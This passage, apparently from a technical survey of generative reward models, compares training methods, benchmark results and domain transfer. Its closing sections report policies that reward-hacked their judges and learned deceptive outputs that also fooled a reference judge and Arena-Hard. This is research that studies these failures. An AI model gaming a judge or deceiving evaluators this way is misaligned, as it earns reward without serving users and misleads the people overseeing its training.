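and gives the token a weight of σ(5Δ_t) in an extra training term. A token that becomes twice as likely with the rubric in view gets a weight of 0.97, and one that becomes half as likely gets 0.03. The judge thus learns mostly from those of its own choices that the rubric supports.

The ablations fit this division of labour. The full method reached 65.75% accuracy on individual criteria and 35.25% overlap with human criteria. Without the probe, criterion accuracy dropped to 56.45%. Without the reference rubric, accuracy fell only to 63.37%, but overlap fell to 28.76%, below its level before reinforcement learning. This drop in overlap would be expected if the judge had found easier criteria.

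The probe also needs its own training. When an untrained 4-billion-parameter model replaced it, the judge averaged 78.5% on RewardBench and RM-Bench, no better than the 78.6% it reached without a probe. A trained probe of the same size raised the average to 79.7%, while an untrained model eight times as large raised it only to 78.9%.

### Starting from the differences

RightDiff starts one step earlier, by identifying how the two answers differ. Its judge lists up to six differences, quotes the relevant words from each answer, and marks each difference as material or immaterial. It then turns the material differences into criteria, applies them one by one, and weighs the findings. For the ocean pair, one material difference is that A names two animals and B names three. An immaterial one is that B is a full sentence. The material difference might become the criterion "gives the number of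 species requested".

To produce training examples, Chen, Huang and colleagues have a teacher model carry out these steps in separate prompts, without the label. When the teacher writes the rubric, it sees only the user's prompt and the list of differences, not the two answers. This is meant to stop it from choosing a favourite and then writing criteria to suit. The isolation is only partial, since the list describes what each answer does and quotes up to 20 words at a time. It also applies only to the training examples, because the finished judge writes everything in one pass with both answers in view.

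A program then discards examples whose verdict contradicts the label or whose quotations don't appear word for word in the answers. The material differences and criteria in the remaining examples become the reference evidence for reinforcement learning, where the reward is

$$R=R_{\mathrm{out}}\times\frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)\in\sigma^{\star}}s_{ij}$$

Here *K* is the number of reference items, σ* is the best one-to-one matching between the judge's claims and those items, and *s_ij* is a match score from 0 to 1. A separate language model does the matching and gives no credit for false claims about the answers. If the judge makes more than *K* claims, only the first *K* count.

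Each rule closes a particular loophole. Without the limit on claims, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3. Without one-to-one matching, a single vague claim could match several reference items. The rate of correct verdicts without matching evidence was then 9.4%, compared with 5.1% for the full method. That rate was 10.2% when the developers added the two rewards instead of multiplying them.

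RightDiff's prompts also instruct the judge to ignore length and formatting unless the user asked for them. This blocks a common shortcut, but whether these features should count is disputed. Length was one of the most frequent causes of disagreement between annotators in the datasets of Zhang and colleagues, and some of those annotators presumably just wanted a shorter answer.

### What remains in the ablations

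The fairest test of each remedy is to compare it with outcome-only reward on the same base model and data. The table gives the difference in average benchmark accuracy. The benchmarks vary between papers, so the gains can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Who wrote the reference reasons | Extra models in training | Gain over outcome-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF | People, for 22% of pairs | GPT-5 mini to compare critiques, and MetaRM | 1.9 points (7B judge) |
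| Wang, Liu and colleagues | People, for every pair | GPT-5 to split explanations, and a 30B model to match them | 6.1 points (14B), 4.3 points (30B) |
| STEP-GRM (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) | A 397B language model | A 4B probe | 1.4 points (4B) |
| RightDiff (Chen, Huang and colleagues) | A 397B language model | A 35B model to match claims | 2.5 points (8B) |

The figure for RM-NLHF differs from the published one because the paper miscalculated an average. It reports 64.8% with the reward for reasons and 61.6% without it, a gain of 3.2 points, but the seven benchmark scores behind the first figure have a mean of only 63.4%. The other averages in the same ablation are correct. The mistake also affects a claim about MetaRM. When MetaRM was also trained on pairs without human critiques, using rough stand-in scores, the result was 63.3%, and the paper concluded that training on HelpSteer3 alone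 was clearly better. With the corrected average, the two are practically tied.

All four gains are modest compared with the effect of the base model. Wang, Liu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter judge scored 83.6% on RM-Bench with outcome-only reward. The 8-billion-parameter versions of STEP-GRM and RightDiff scored 75.7% and 76.1% with the models' longer reasoning mode turned off. A developer with a fixed budget might do better to start with a larger or more capable judge and supervise its reasons later.

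Some evidence suggests that better reasons also help the policy. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained one policy with each of their two 30-billion-parameter judges. The policy from the judge with supervised reasons scored 69.1% on creative writing and the other scored 62.0%, but their margins of error overlapped on difficult general prompts. With RM-NLHF's judges, the policy from the judge with supervised reasons won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%. The STEP-GRM and RightDiff papers compare their policies with those from other teams' reward models, but not with policies from their own outcome-only judges, so their results can't isolate the effect of the reasons.

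### Human reasons and synthetic ones

The methods in both Chen papers don't need human reasons in training, which makes them much easier to scale, but the judge learns to agree with a language model's account of why an answer is better. Chen, Huang and colleagues describe RightDiff's reference evidence as human-verified, but the checks in their method are automatic. The verdict has to match the label, and the quotations have to be genuine. A teacher that reached the right verdict for a poor reason would pass both checks. By the arithmetic at the start of this section, if a teacher is 90% accurate and guesses whenever it can't reason soundly, 11% of its correct verdicts would rest on unsound reasons.

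The source of the references also affects how good a judge looks. On HelpSteer3, RightDiff recovers 79.6% of the reference evidence, while STEP-GRM's criteria overlap with the reference criteria by only 35.25%. These are different measures, so we can't compare them directly, but the references also came from different sources. RightDiff's came from Qwen3.7-Max, in the same format that the judge had learned from another Qwen model. STEP-GRM's came from people's written feedback, which a language model only reorganised. Some of RightDiff's high score probably reflects a shared way of describing answers.

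Human explanations are expensive to collect, though perhaps less so than they seem. Wang, Liu and colleagues point out that asking annotators to explain their choices already makes the labels more reliable, so the explanations are partly a by-product of careful labelling. To use them, RM-NLHF compares critiques and updates MetaRM, which lengthened each training step by 26% for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% for the 32-billion-parameter one, even with some of the work running in parallel. The calls to GPT-5 mini cost extra. None of the four methods needs its auxiliary models after training.

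Even a critique that matches every human point may not be what produced the verdict. The judge could have learned to write the expected reasons and still choose by length. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, some verdicts contradicted the critiques, which shows that a critique does not always determine the verdict. The measures above only compare texts. A more direct test would alter the critique, for instance by changing "names three" to "names two", and check whether the verdict changed.

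It is also unclear how far the improvement extends beyond data that includes reference reasons. In experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues, supervising the reasons raised rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.37 on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data, but only from 0.24 to 0.25 on creative writing. The RM-NLHF team warn that HelpSteer3's critiques may not suit people in other regions or cultures, who may prefer answers for different reasons.

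## How judges perform outside the domains they were trained on

A judge in use has to score answers to prompts unlike any in its training pairs. One argument for generative reward models is that they handle such prompts better than scalar models do. Mahan and colleagues supported this argument in 2024 by training several kinds of reward model on the same pairs, then testing them on similar pairs and on a benchmark from a different source.

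### The same training pairs, a different test

The training pairs came from UltraFeedback, where the preferred response is the one GPT-4 rated higher. Held-out UltraFeedback pairs were the in-domain test, and RewardBench was the out-of-domain test. Every model started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Judge | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct verdict | 52.25% | 60.60% |
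| Untrained, with a critique | 67.75% | 75.18% or 77.8% |
| STaR-SFT (trained on its own correct critiques) | 67.4% | 77.05% |
| Trained, direct verdict | 73–74% | 78.9% |
| STaR-DPO (trained on correct and incorrect critiques) | 73.9% | 81.9% |

The paper gives two different RewardBench figures for the untrained judge. The Bradley-Terry model also reached 73–74% on UltraFeedback but did worse than the trained direct verdict on RewardBench. Written critiques helped most in the safety category, where STaR-DPO scored 91.0% and the best model without critiques scored 81.8%.

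The generative judges transferred better, but the margin was modest and came partly from extra computation. Each generative score is a majority vote over 32 samples, while a scalar model scores each answer once. Mahan and colleagues report that voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench. If that figure is for STaR-DPO, as their text suggests, the model would score about 78% with a single critique, no better than the judge trained to give its verdict directly.

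The result was more striking in a second experiment, which took its training pairs from UltraInteract, a collection of mathematics, coding and logic problems. On held-out UltraInteract pairs, the models without critiques scored around 94% and STaR-DPO scored 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, STaR-DPO led with 87.2%, while the direct-verdict model scored 70.8% and the Bradley-Terry model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that scores below 50% systematically prefers the wrong answer, so the Bradley-Terry model had probably learned some surface feature that marks good answers in UltraInteract and bad ones in RewardBench.

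The same training did not help outside reasoning. The untrained judge scored 78.0% on RewardBench's other categories, while STaR-DPO scored 75.0%. STaR-DPO's skill transferred from one set of reasoning problems to another, but on chat and safety its only advantage was that it lost less ability than the scalar models did. Much of the apparent transfer may be ability that the base model already had and that training left intact.

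Training a judge to write critiques doesn't guarantee that it will do well on unfamiliar data. Judges trained by rationalisation, in which a model that knows the label writes the reasons, matched STaR-DPO on familiar pairs but fell below the untrained judge on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the reasons were too unlike what the judge would write itself. In another test, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the critiques for the first of three rounds of training. Accuracy on UltraFeedback barely changed (70.50%, 70.13%, 69.58%), while accuracy on RewardBench dropped from 77.09% to 63.43%. A developer who tested only on UltraFeedback, the familiar data, would have missed the decline. But when GPT-4 wrote the first critiques, both scores rose from round to round, so there is no simple rule about whose critiques are safe to use.

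The experiments varied the training method and used two training sets. They did not vary the base model or test the scalar model with far more or far better data.

### What the test labels rest on

Comparing scores across domains requires knowing how each benchmark determines which answer is better. The descriptions below follow the appendix of Liu and colleagues, except for JudgeBench's subjects, which were covered earlier.

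| Benchmark | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs from 23 sources, built semi-automatically and then checked by people |
| RM-Bench | Nearly identical answers, one of them with an error, in several styles |
| PPE Correctness | Checks against the known answers of five existing benchmarks |
| PPE Preference | About 16,000 human votes from Arena |
| RMB | GPT-4's ratings under principles written for each prompt, with human checks |
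| JudgeBench | Correctness on hard knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding problems |

PPE stands for Preference Proxy Evaluations. A high score on RMB partly reflects agreement with GPT-4. RewardBench scores are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues point out that the RewardBench paper does not describe how people validated the pairs, and that it acknowledges possible spurious correlations in the reasoning part. Such a correlation may explain the Bradley-Terry model's poor result above.

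Domains with checkable answers also have cleaner training labels. For *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) made many of their training pairs by sampling answers to questions with known solutions and using a program to sort them into right and wrong. For advice or fiction, someone has to choose the better answer. When Liu and colleagues had language models relabel their human-verified pairs without human guidance, the models matched the verified label on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. Such a label is worth 0.25 of a clean one on objective pairs and 0.07 on subjective pairs by the noise formula given earlier, so a developer would need almost four times as many subjective labels to learn as much.

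Noisy chat labels are a reason to expect training to produce judges that do worse in chat than in mathematics and coding. They explain low chat scores on RM-Bench less well, because its chat pairs, like its mathematics and coding pairs, differ by an error, such as a changed word that makes a sentence false. A judge with a low chat score on RM-Bench missed the errors or preferred the style of the incorrect answers, so differences in taste can't explain the score.

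### One judge, four domains

The papers that introduce RightDiff (Chen, Huang and colleagues) and STEP-GRM (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) break RM-Bench scores down by domain. The table shows some of these scores.

| Judge | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM (Qwen3-8B) | 54.2 | 86.4 | 65.5 | 91.3 |
| RM-R1 (DeepSeek-distilled 7B) | 64.0 | 83.9 | 56.2 | 85.3 |
| RM-R1 (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 66.6 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 92.6 |
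| FARE (Qwen3-8B) | 62.0 | 71.6 | 59.2 | 89.4 |
| RightDiff (Qwen3-8B) | 73.1 | 75.9 | 63.2 | 92.4 |
| STEP-GRM (Qwen3-8B) | 71.2 | 73.4 | 64.2 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4o, untrained as a judge | 67.2 | 67.5 | 63.6 | 91.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (scalar) | 69.5 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 91.9 |

JudgeLRM has the best mathematics score in either paper, but its chat score is close to chance. Its overall score of 74.4% is still less than two points below RightDiff's 76.1%. A developer who compared only the averages would think the two judges were nearly equal, and would discover JudgeLRM's weakness on chat after training a policy on conversations.

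Judges can rank differently even on test sets that share a domain name. JudgeLRM beat RightDiff on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, 96.6% to 89.4%, but lost on the benchmark's hard chat pairs, 60.5% to 82.6%. The ordinary pairs evidently contain differences that almost any judge will notice.

No judge in either paper exceeds 66.6% on RM-Bench's coding pairs, even though a program can test code as easily as it can check a sum. This suggests that clean labels don't fully explain a judge's accuracy. They help a judge learn what to look for, but it must still be able to find bugs by reading the code without running it.

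The two versions of RM-R1 show how much a judge's performance across domains can depend on its base model. Their preference training sets were almost the same size (about 73,000 and 74,000 pairs), but one version started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the other from a general assistant. The first scored 17 points higher in mathematics, but in tests by Sun and colleagues it scored only 53.5% on PPE Preference, compared with 65.2% for the second. The base model may not explain all of these differences, because only the second version was also trained on stronger models' judgments.

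### Solving a problem and judging it

If a judge's mathematics comes from its base model, one would expect it to judge correctly whenever it can solve the problem itself. Sun and colleagues found that it often doesn't. They gave models problems to solve, then gave them pairs of answers to the same problems to judge, and measured

$$P(\text{wrong verdict}\mid\text{model solved the problem})$$

which they call the solve-to-judge gap. Across the popular models they surveyed, it ranged from 14.9% to 35.2%. With the correct answer supplied in the prompt, accuracy in judging rose to around 95% for all of them, so they could compare answers perfectly well once they had something to compare with.

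In one example, the point (4, 7) is on the graph of *y* = 3*f*(2*x*) + 1, and the question asks for the sum of the coordinates of a point that must be on the graph of *f*. Substituting gives *f*(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem correctly when asked to, but as a judge it approved an answer of 4, based on the point (2, 2), and marked the correct answer as wrong. Its critique commented on the steps of each answer without redoing the calculation.

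For that model, the gap averaged 37.3% across three sets of problems, which is high given that guessing would produce 50%. A judge would produce that gap if it guessed on about three quarters of the problems it could solve and used its own solution on the rest. The average slightly overstates the problem, because two of the three sets are multiple choice and a model can "solve" those questions by luck. But the gap was still 33.7% on MATH, where lucky answers are rare.

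The remedy, Solve-to-Judge or S2J, has the judge write its own solution before it compares the two answers. A right verdict earns a reward of 0.5 and a right solution another 0.5. For subjective prompts, which have no right solution, a scalar reward model scores the judge's own answer, *s*, along with the better and worse answers in the pair, *s_b* and *s_w*. The judge earns the second 0.5 if its score is closer to the better answer's than to the worse one's. Since this reward applies only when the scalar model itself ranks the pair correctly, the condition amounts to

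$$s>\frac{s_b+s_w}{2}$$

If the two answers score 3 and 1, the judge's own attempt has to score above 2.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs with each part of the reward and with both.

| Reward | Solve-to-judge gap | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 37.3% | 56.7% | 60.4% |
| Own solution only | 44.5% | 53.4% | 52.5% |
| Verdict only | 30.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
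| Both | 21.1% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

Training the model only to solve problems made it a worse judge, so the benefit comes from tying the solution to the verdict. If we assume the judge tosses a coin whenever it doesn't use its own solution, the fully trained judge uses its solution on about 58% of the problems it can solve, up from 25% before training and 39% with the verdict-only reward, but still fails to use it on the other 42%.

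A judge that can't solve a problem gains nothing from making better use of its own solution. Sun and colleagues found that models with similar problem-solving ability judged about equally well, and they treat solving as the bottleneck. This measure of ability also has no obvious counterpart for a condolence letter, because there is no way to tell whether the model "solved" it.

### Scalar models with better data

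Mahan and colleagues compared generative and scalar reward models on the same fairly small datasets. Scalar models have since been trained on much more data. Liu and colleagues trained their Skywork-Reward-V2 models on 26 million curated preference pairs, using the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

The RightDiff paper says its judge outperforms all open-source reward models on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The paper leaves Skywork-Reward-V2 out of its comparison table, although it cites the Skywork-Reward-V2 report as a source of its training data. The published scores are as follows.

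| Model | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RightDiff (Qwen3-8B) | Generative | 86.1 | 76.1 |
| STEP-GRM (Qwen3-8B) | Generative | 87.2 | 75.7 |
| RM-R1 (DeepSeek-distilled 32B) | Generative | 90.9 | 83.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-1.7B) | Scalar | 90.3 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | Scalar | 93.7 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | Scalar | 96.4 | 92.8 |

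The claim is wrong by a wide margin. The scalar model built on the same Qwen3-8B base leads RightDiff by 7.6 points on RewardBench and 6.5 on RM-Bench. A scalar model with 1.7 billion parameters and the larger RM-R1 also beat RightDiff on both benchmarks, and STEP-GRM has a slightly higher average (81.5 against 81.1).

Different teams ran these tests, and their results sometimes differ. The two sources report RM-Bench scores of 67.7% and 69.2% for ArmoRM, an older scalar model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet they report 61.0% and 74.5%, perhaps because they used different prompts or versions. Discrepancies this large are a reason to distrust small differences between generative judges tested in separate papers. The gap between RightDiff and Skywork-Reward-V2 is larger than ArmoRM's 1.5-point discrepancy.

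S2J does no better against scalar models, which its comparison table omits. Its judge averages 72.7% over RewardBench, RMB and the two PPE tests. Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama-3.1-8B, the scalar model that supplied its rewards for subjective prompts, averages 85.9% on the same four benchmarks, according to Liu and colleagues. Sun and colleagues used samples of the larger test sets, so the averages aren't strictly comparable, but the 8-billion-parameter scalar model was clearly the stronger judge.

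These results do not show that scalar models transfer better. About 40% of Skywork-Reward-V2's training pairs are requests for information, a third are coding, 11% ask for advice and 7.5% are mathematics. These categories cover most of what the benchmarks contain. The training data may also include reworded benchmark problems. Liu and colleagues removed pairs that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, and a later, stricter search found no real overlap, but neither check would reliably catch rewording. RightDiff, by contrast, trained on about 55,000 pairs. A fair test of the two designs would need a generative judge trained on the full Skywork collection, and neither paper includes one.

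Reasoning models also still perform better in some subjects. Liu and colleagues compared their models on JudgeBench with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that had no special training as a judge.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 |

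The coding part has only 42 pairs, so the perfect score deserves some caution. Still, the pattern makes sense, because more thought helps a great deal with logic and code, where a judge can work out which answer is right, and much less with facts, which it has to know already. o3-mini is now an old model and its successors reason far better, so the advantage in logic and code has probably grown.

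### Specialist fields and other languages

Most evidence about judges comes from subjects that ordinary annotators or programs can check. In medicine, law or advanced science, only a specialist can say which answer is better, and specialist labels are scarce even in the best training sets. Liu and colleagues' annotators sometimes met pairs that required expertise to judge, and they discarded any pair they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues write that, unless the team pays for experts, language models with search tools are the only practical way to label such pairs. The hardest specialist questions are therefore the most likely to be missing from the data or labeled by a model.

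Sun and colleagues measured the solve-to-judge gap on three datasets. One was GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions and answers written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry.

| Judge | Gap on MATH | Gap on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 33.7% | 44.5% |
| RM-R1 (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 16.9% | 49.7% |
| S2J (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 12.1% | 32.5% |

RM-R1's training as a judge halved the gap in mathematics. In graduate science (GPQA), its verdicts were no better than chance even on questions it had answered correctly. The gap's rise there from 44.5% may be due to chance, since the sample had at most 512 pairs and the model solved only some of them, but there is no sign that the improvement in mathematics carried over. S2J's improvement did carry over, though it was about half as large as in mathematics. Lucky guesses inflate all the GPQA figures because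 each question has only four options.

Popular votes are an even poorer preparation for expert subjects, as the near-chance results of Driss and colleagues' vote-trained model showed.

A developer in a professional field may start without expert labels. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) examines such a case, an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 training scenarios, from gum assessment to infection control. The team fine-tuned two small models on them and had five general-purpose LLM judges rate the coaching on seven measures. Three judges ran on local hardware and two were commercial services.

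Without experts, DeShong and colleagues could only test whether the local judges resembled the commercial ones. On six of seven measures, two of the three local judges had rank correlations with the commercial judges that were statistically indistinguishable from the commercial judges' correlation with each other. The screening also revealed that some answers had been cut off midway, which had lowered one coach's scores, and that one commercial judge was flagging hallucinations that no other judge flagged.

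The lone judge may have raised false alarms, or it may have been the only one to notice invented clinical facts. Comparing the judges with each other can't settle which, and DeShong and colleagues note that judges can agree and all be wrong. No dental hygienist has graded the answers. As a last step, the researchers propose that experts grade independently, without seeing the judges' scores, and that a judge be kept only if it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other. Until someone does this, the study can help choose which judges to test against experts, but it provides little evidence about whether any of them can recognise good dental coaching.

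Comparing judges with experts in this way also avoids setting an impossible standard. If two hygienists agree on 75% of answers, a judge that agrees with each of them 75% of the time performs as well as a third hygienist would.

Preference data is similarly scarce in languages other than English. More than 95% of Liu and colleagues' pairs are in English and about 2.5% are in Chinese, which leaves at most 2.5% for all other languages. None of their seven main benchmarks is designed to test judging in other languages, so a score of 96.4% on RewardBench doesn't show how the model would rank two answers in Swahili.

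### Whether a broader mixture is enough

One response to these problems is to train a single judge on many domains at once. Austin Xu and colleagues did this with FARE, training it on several kinds of evaluation task, mainly in domains that require reasoning. In the per-domain table above, FARE's scores vary less across domains than JudgeLRM's, but it leads in none, and RightDiff and STEP-GRM, which use the same base model, both beat it in all four. This suggests that a multi-task mixture is no substitute for good supervision in each domain. It isn't evidence against broad training itself, because RightDiff and STEP-GRM were also trained on mixtures of general requests, mathematics and code.

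The best evidence on mixtures comes from Sun and colleagues, who built theirs up one source at a time.

| Training data | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 60.4% |
| Mathematics | 62.8% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics and general knowledge | 63.1% | 59.8% |
| Mathematics, general knowledge and human preferences | 65.5% | 64.3% |

Training on mathematics alone made the judge better at recognising correct answers but almost 6 points worse at predicting what people prefer. Adding general knowledge questions recovered most of that loss, but only adding human preferences from HelpSteer3 raised preference prediction above its starting level. The human preferences also further improved the judge's recognition of correct answers. A broad mixture is therefore well worth using, because it includes the kinds of data the judge will meet. The table gives no reason to expect that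 the judge would also have improved on a fourth, unrelated domain.

Skywork-Reward-V2 suggests the same at a much larger scale, with 26 million training pairs. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, its best standard model scores 98.4% on whether an answer keeps to the subject and 96.7% on safety, but 77.6% on mathematics and 66.2% on precise instructions, such as the request for exactly two species. These scores span 32 points. The best of the other models in the comparison scored 55.3% on precise instructions.

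Training a judge on many domains is also difficult because domains can have opposite standards. A good advertisement is short, while good feedback on a student's treatment plan may need to cover every risk. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that when they mixed pairs with opposite preferences, reward models tended to rely on irrelevant features such as text format. Writing out the standard for each pair beforehand helped to avoid this. They consider the finding under-studied and left it out of their main results, but it fits what happens when labels leave out their criteria. A judge for a new field therefore needs examples from that field, or at least a written standard for it, and some expert-labelled pairs to test whether either has worked.

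## Why test accuracy does not show whether a judge will work in training

Accuracy on expert-labelled pairs measures how well a judge ranks a fixed set of answers. In training, the policy shifts towards whatever the judge scores highly, so the judge soon has to score answers unlike any in its test set, and it overrates more and more of them.

### A rare error can take over

The training objective given earlier, in which β is the price of drifting from the original policy, has an exact solution. The best policy is

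$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *Z(x)* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a judge scores ordinary answers to the ocean prompt at 5 out of 9 but gives a 9 to one kind of worthless answer, which the original policy writes once in 1,000 attempts. If β is 1, the best policy writes the worthless kind about 5% of the time. If β is 0.5, it does so 75% of the time, and with no penalty it writes nothing else. Yet a test set of 700 answers from the original policy would contain fewer than one such answer on average, so the flaw would hardly affect the judge's test accuracy.

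A policy can learn to exploit a judge's flaw only if it happens to write answers that trigger it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) considers both how often a policy writes a certain kind of bad answer and how often the judge accepts it. If 4% of the policy's answers are of that kind and the judge accepts 10% of those, one answer in 250 earns an undeserved reward. In the paper's experiments, that is about one per training step, or 300 over a whole run. A policy had exploited a deliberately flawed judge at roughly that scale. A list of a judge's flaws doesn't show which ones will matter, because that also depends on what the policy tends to write.

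Even a moderate bias in a judge can have a large effect on the policy it is used to train. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) trained a policy by DPO on 240 pairs labelled by a judge. The shorter answer had won in 68% of the pairs on which judgments agreed. The prompt asked for about 300 characters, but the trained policy's median output was 75. Matching the two answers in each pair to within 30 characters raised the median only to 170, because the target colloquial style also tends to be brief.

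*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that the missing property is calibration. Of the answers that a calibrated judge scores at 0.8, about 80% are correct, and this should remain true as the policy changes. A fixed test set can show whether the scores are calibrated at the start of training, but not whether they stay calibrated. The paper also notes that DeepSeek avoided learned reward models when training its reasoning model R1, because of their cost and the risk of reward hacking.

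### Small judges trained on a stronger judge's labels

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026; not the Skywork-Reward-V2 team) is the most direct test of whether judges that do well on a benchmark also work in training. The study used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as a reference judge. It labelled the training data for a set of smaller judges and later scored the policies those judges had trained. The design follows earlier work on scalar reward models by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Because the same model provides the labels and the final scores, a poor result can't be blamed on a mismatch between the labelling and scoring standards.

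The reference judge scored single answers from 0 to 9. After filtering, this gave about 164,000 training examples, covering many kinds of request. Liu, Yu and colleagues used them to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some became non-reasoning judges, which output a score directly. Others became reasoning judges, which first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning along with its scores. These then went through reinforcement learning with a reward of

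$$1-\frac{(\hat s-s)^2}{81}$$

where *s* is the reference score and *ŝ* is the judge's own. A judge that is off by one point earns 0.99, and one that is off by three points still earns 0.89. In practice, this last stage mainly improved formatting. Before it, 5–10% of the judges' outputs were badly formed, for example because they never stopped.

To compare the judges with the reference, the team used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters. For numerical scores it is

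$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where *D_o* is the average squared difference between the raters' scores and *D_e* is the difference expected by chance. Multiplied by 100, it is 100 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

Fine-tuning greatly improved the judges and left little difference in test accuracy between reasoning and non-reasoning ones. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge went from 41.7 to 87.8, while the reasoning judges reached 85.9 with 4 billion parameters and 89.3 with 8 billion. A developer who chose by this test would have preferred the large non-reasoning judge to the small reasoning one, especially as the large one doesn't write out its reasoning for every answer.

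### What happened to the policies

Liu, Yu and colleagues then used the judges to train three policies, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO on about 117,000 new prompts. For a more precise reward, they used the judge's expected score, so if the judge gave 6 and 7 a probability of 50% each, the reward would be 6.5. Throughout training, the reference judge scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

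Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking, raising its score from that judge without giving better answers. Most of these policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the reference judge fell. With larger judges, the reference scores usually peaked higher and fell later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall, and neither did adding a KL penalty.

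The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. Their policies also approached the maximum score from the judge used in training, but this time the reference scores rose too. The increase was fairly slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then became much faster. (With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policies still got worse, though less severely.)

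The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge had learned to get high scores by misleading the reference judge rather than serving the user. The researchers inspected about 100 outputs by hand, and all of them used the same strategy. This was still reward hacking, but the policy was now exploiting the reference judge as well as the judge it was trained with.

The judge's prompt already contained safeguards because policies had produced deceptive outputs in preliminary experiments. Liu, Yu and colleagues revised the prompt several times to target the new strategy, but the reference judge still failed to detect it.

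The same outputs also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which a different OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, compares a policy's answers with those of a baseline model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and behind o3's 92.4%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, also relied on deceptive outputs and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The benchmark did not expose the problem, even though it uses different prompts, a different judge and pairwise comparisons.

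### Better agreement did not prevent hacking

The team then changed the judges' training to find out why the reasoning judges had behaved differently. The table compares the pointwise judges.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference | Policies' scores from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.82 | Fell as hacking set in |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics from the reference | 89.72 | Fell as hacking set in |
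| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | Fell as hacking set in |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Fell as hacking set in |
| Reasoning, 8B, low effort | 79.88 | More severe hacking than at medium effort |
| Reasoning, 8B, medium effort | 85.99 | Better, but below high effort on average |
| Reasoning, 4B, high effort | 85.94 | Rose, helped by deceptive outputs |
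| Reasoning, 8B, high effort | 89.34 | Rose, helped by deceptive outputs |

The judge with the highest agreement was one of those whose policies collapsed. It had received rubrics that the reference judge wrote for each prompt. These rubrics raised an untrained judge's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90 and a fine-tuned judge's slightly, but they did not prevent reward hacking.

Judges trained by reinforcement learning alone, without examples of the reference judge's reasoning, also failed. At 4 billion parameters, leaving out the examples lowered agreement by less than one point but completely changed the result of policy training. At 8 billion, the judge trained without examples had the same agreement as the medium-effort judge, but the medium-effort judge trained stronger policies. Effort refers to how much reasoning the reference judge wrote in the examples, and more reasoning improved both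 agreement and the policies the judge trained.

Pairwise judges followed the same pattern. Each answer's reward was the share of other answers to the same prompt that it beat. The non-reasoning judge matched the reference on 90.0% of pairs and the reasoning judge on 94.8%. Training with the non-reasoning judge led to severe reward hacking, while training with the reasoning judge led to high reference scores and deceptive outputs.

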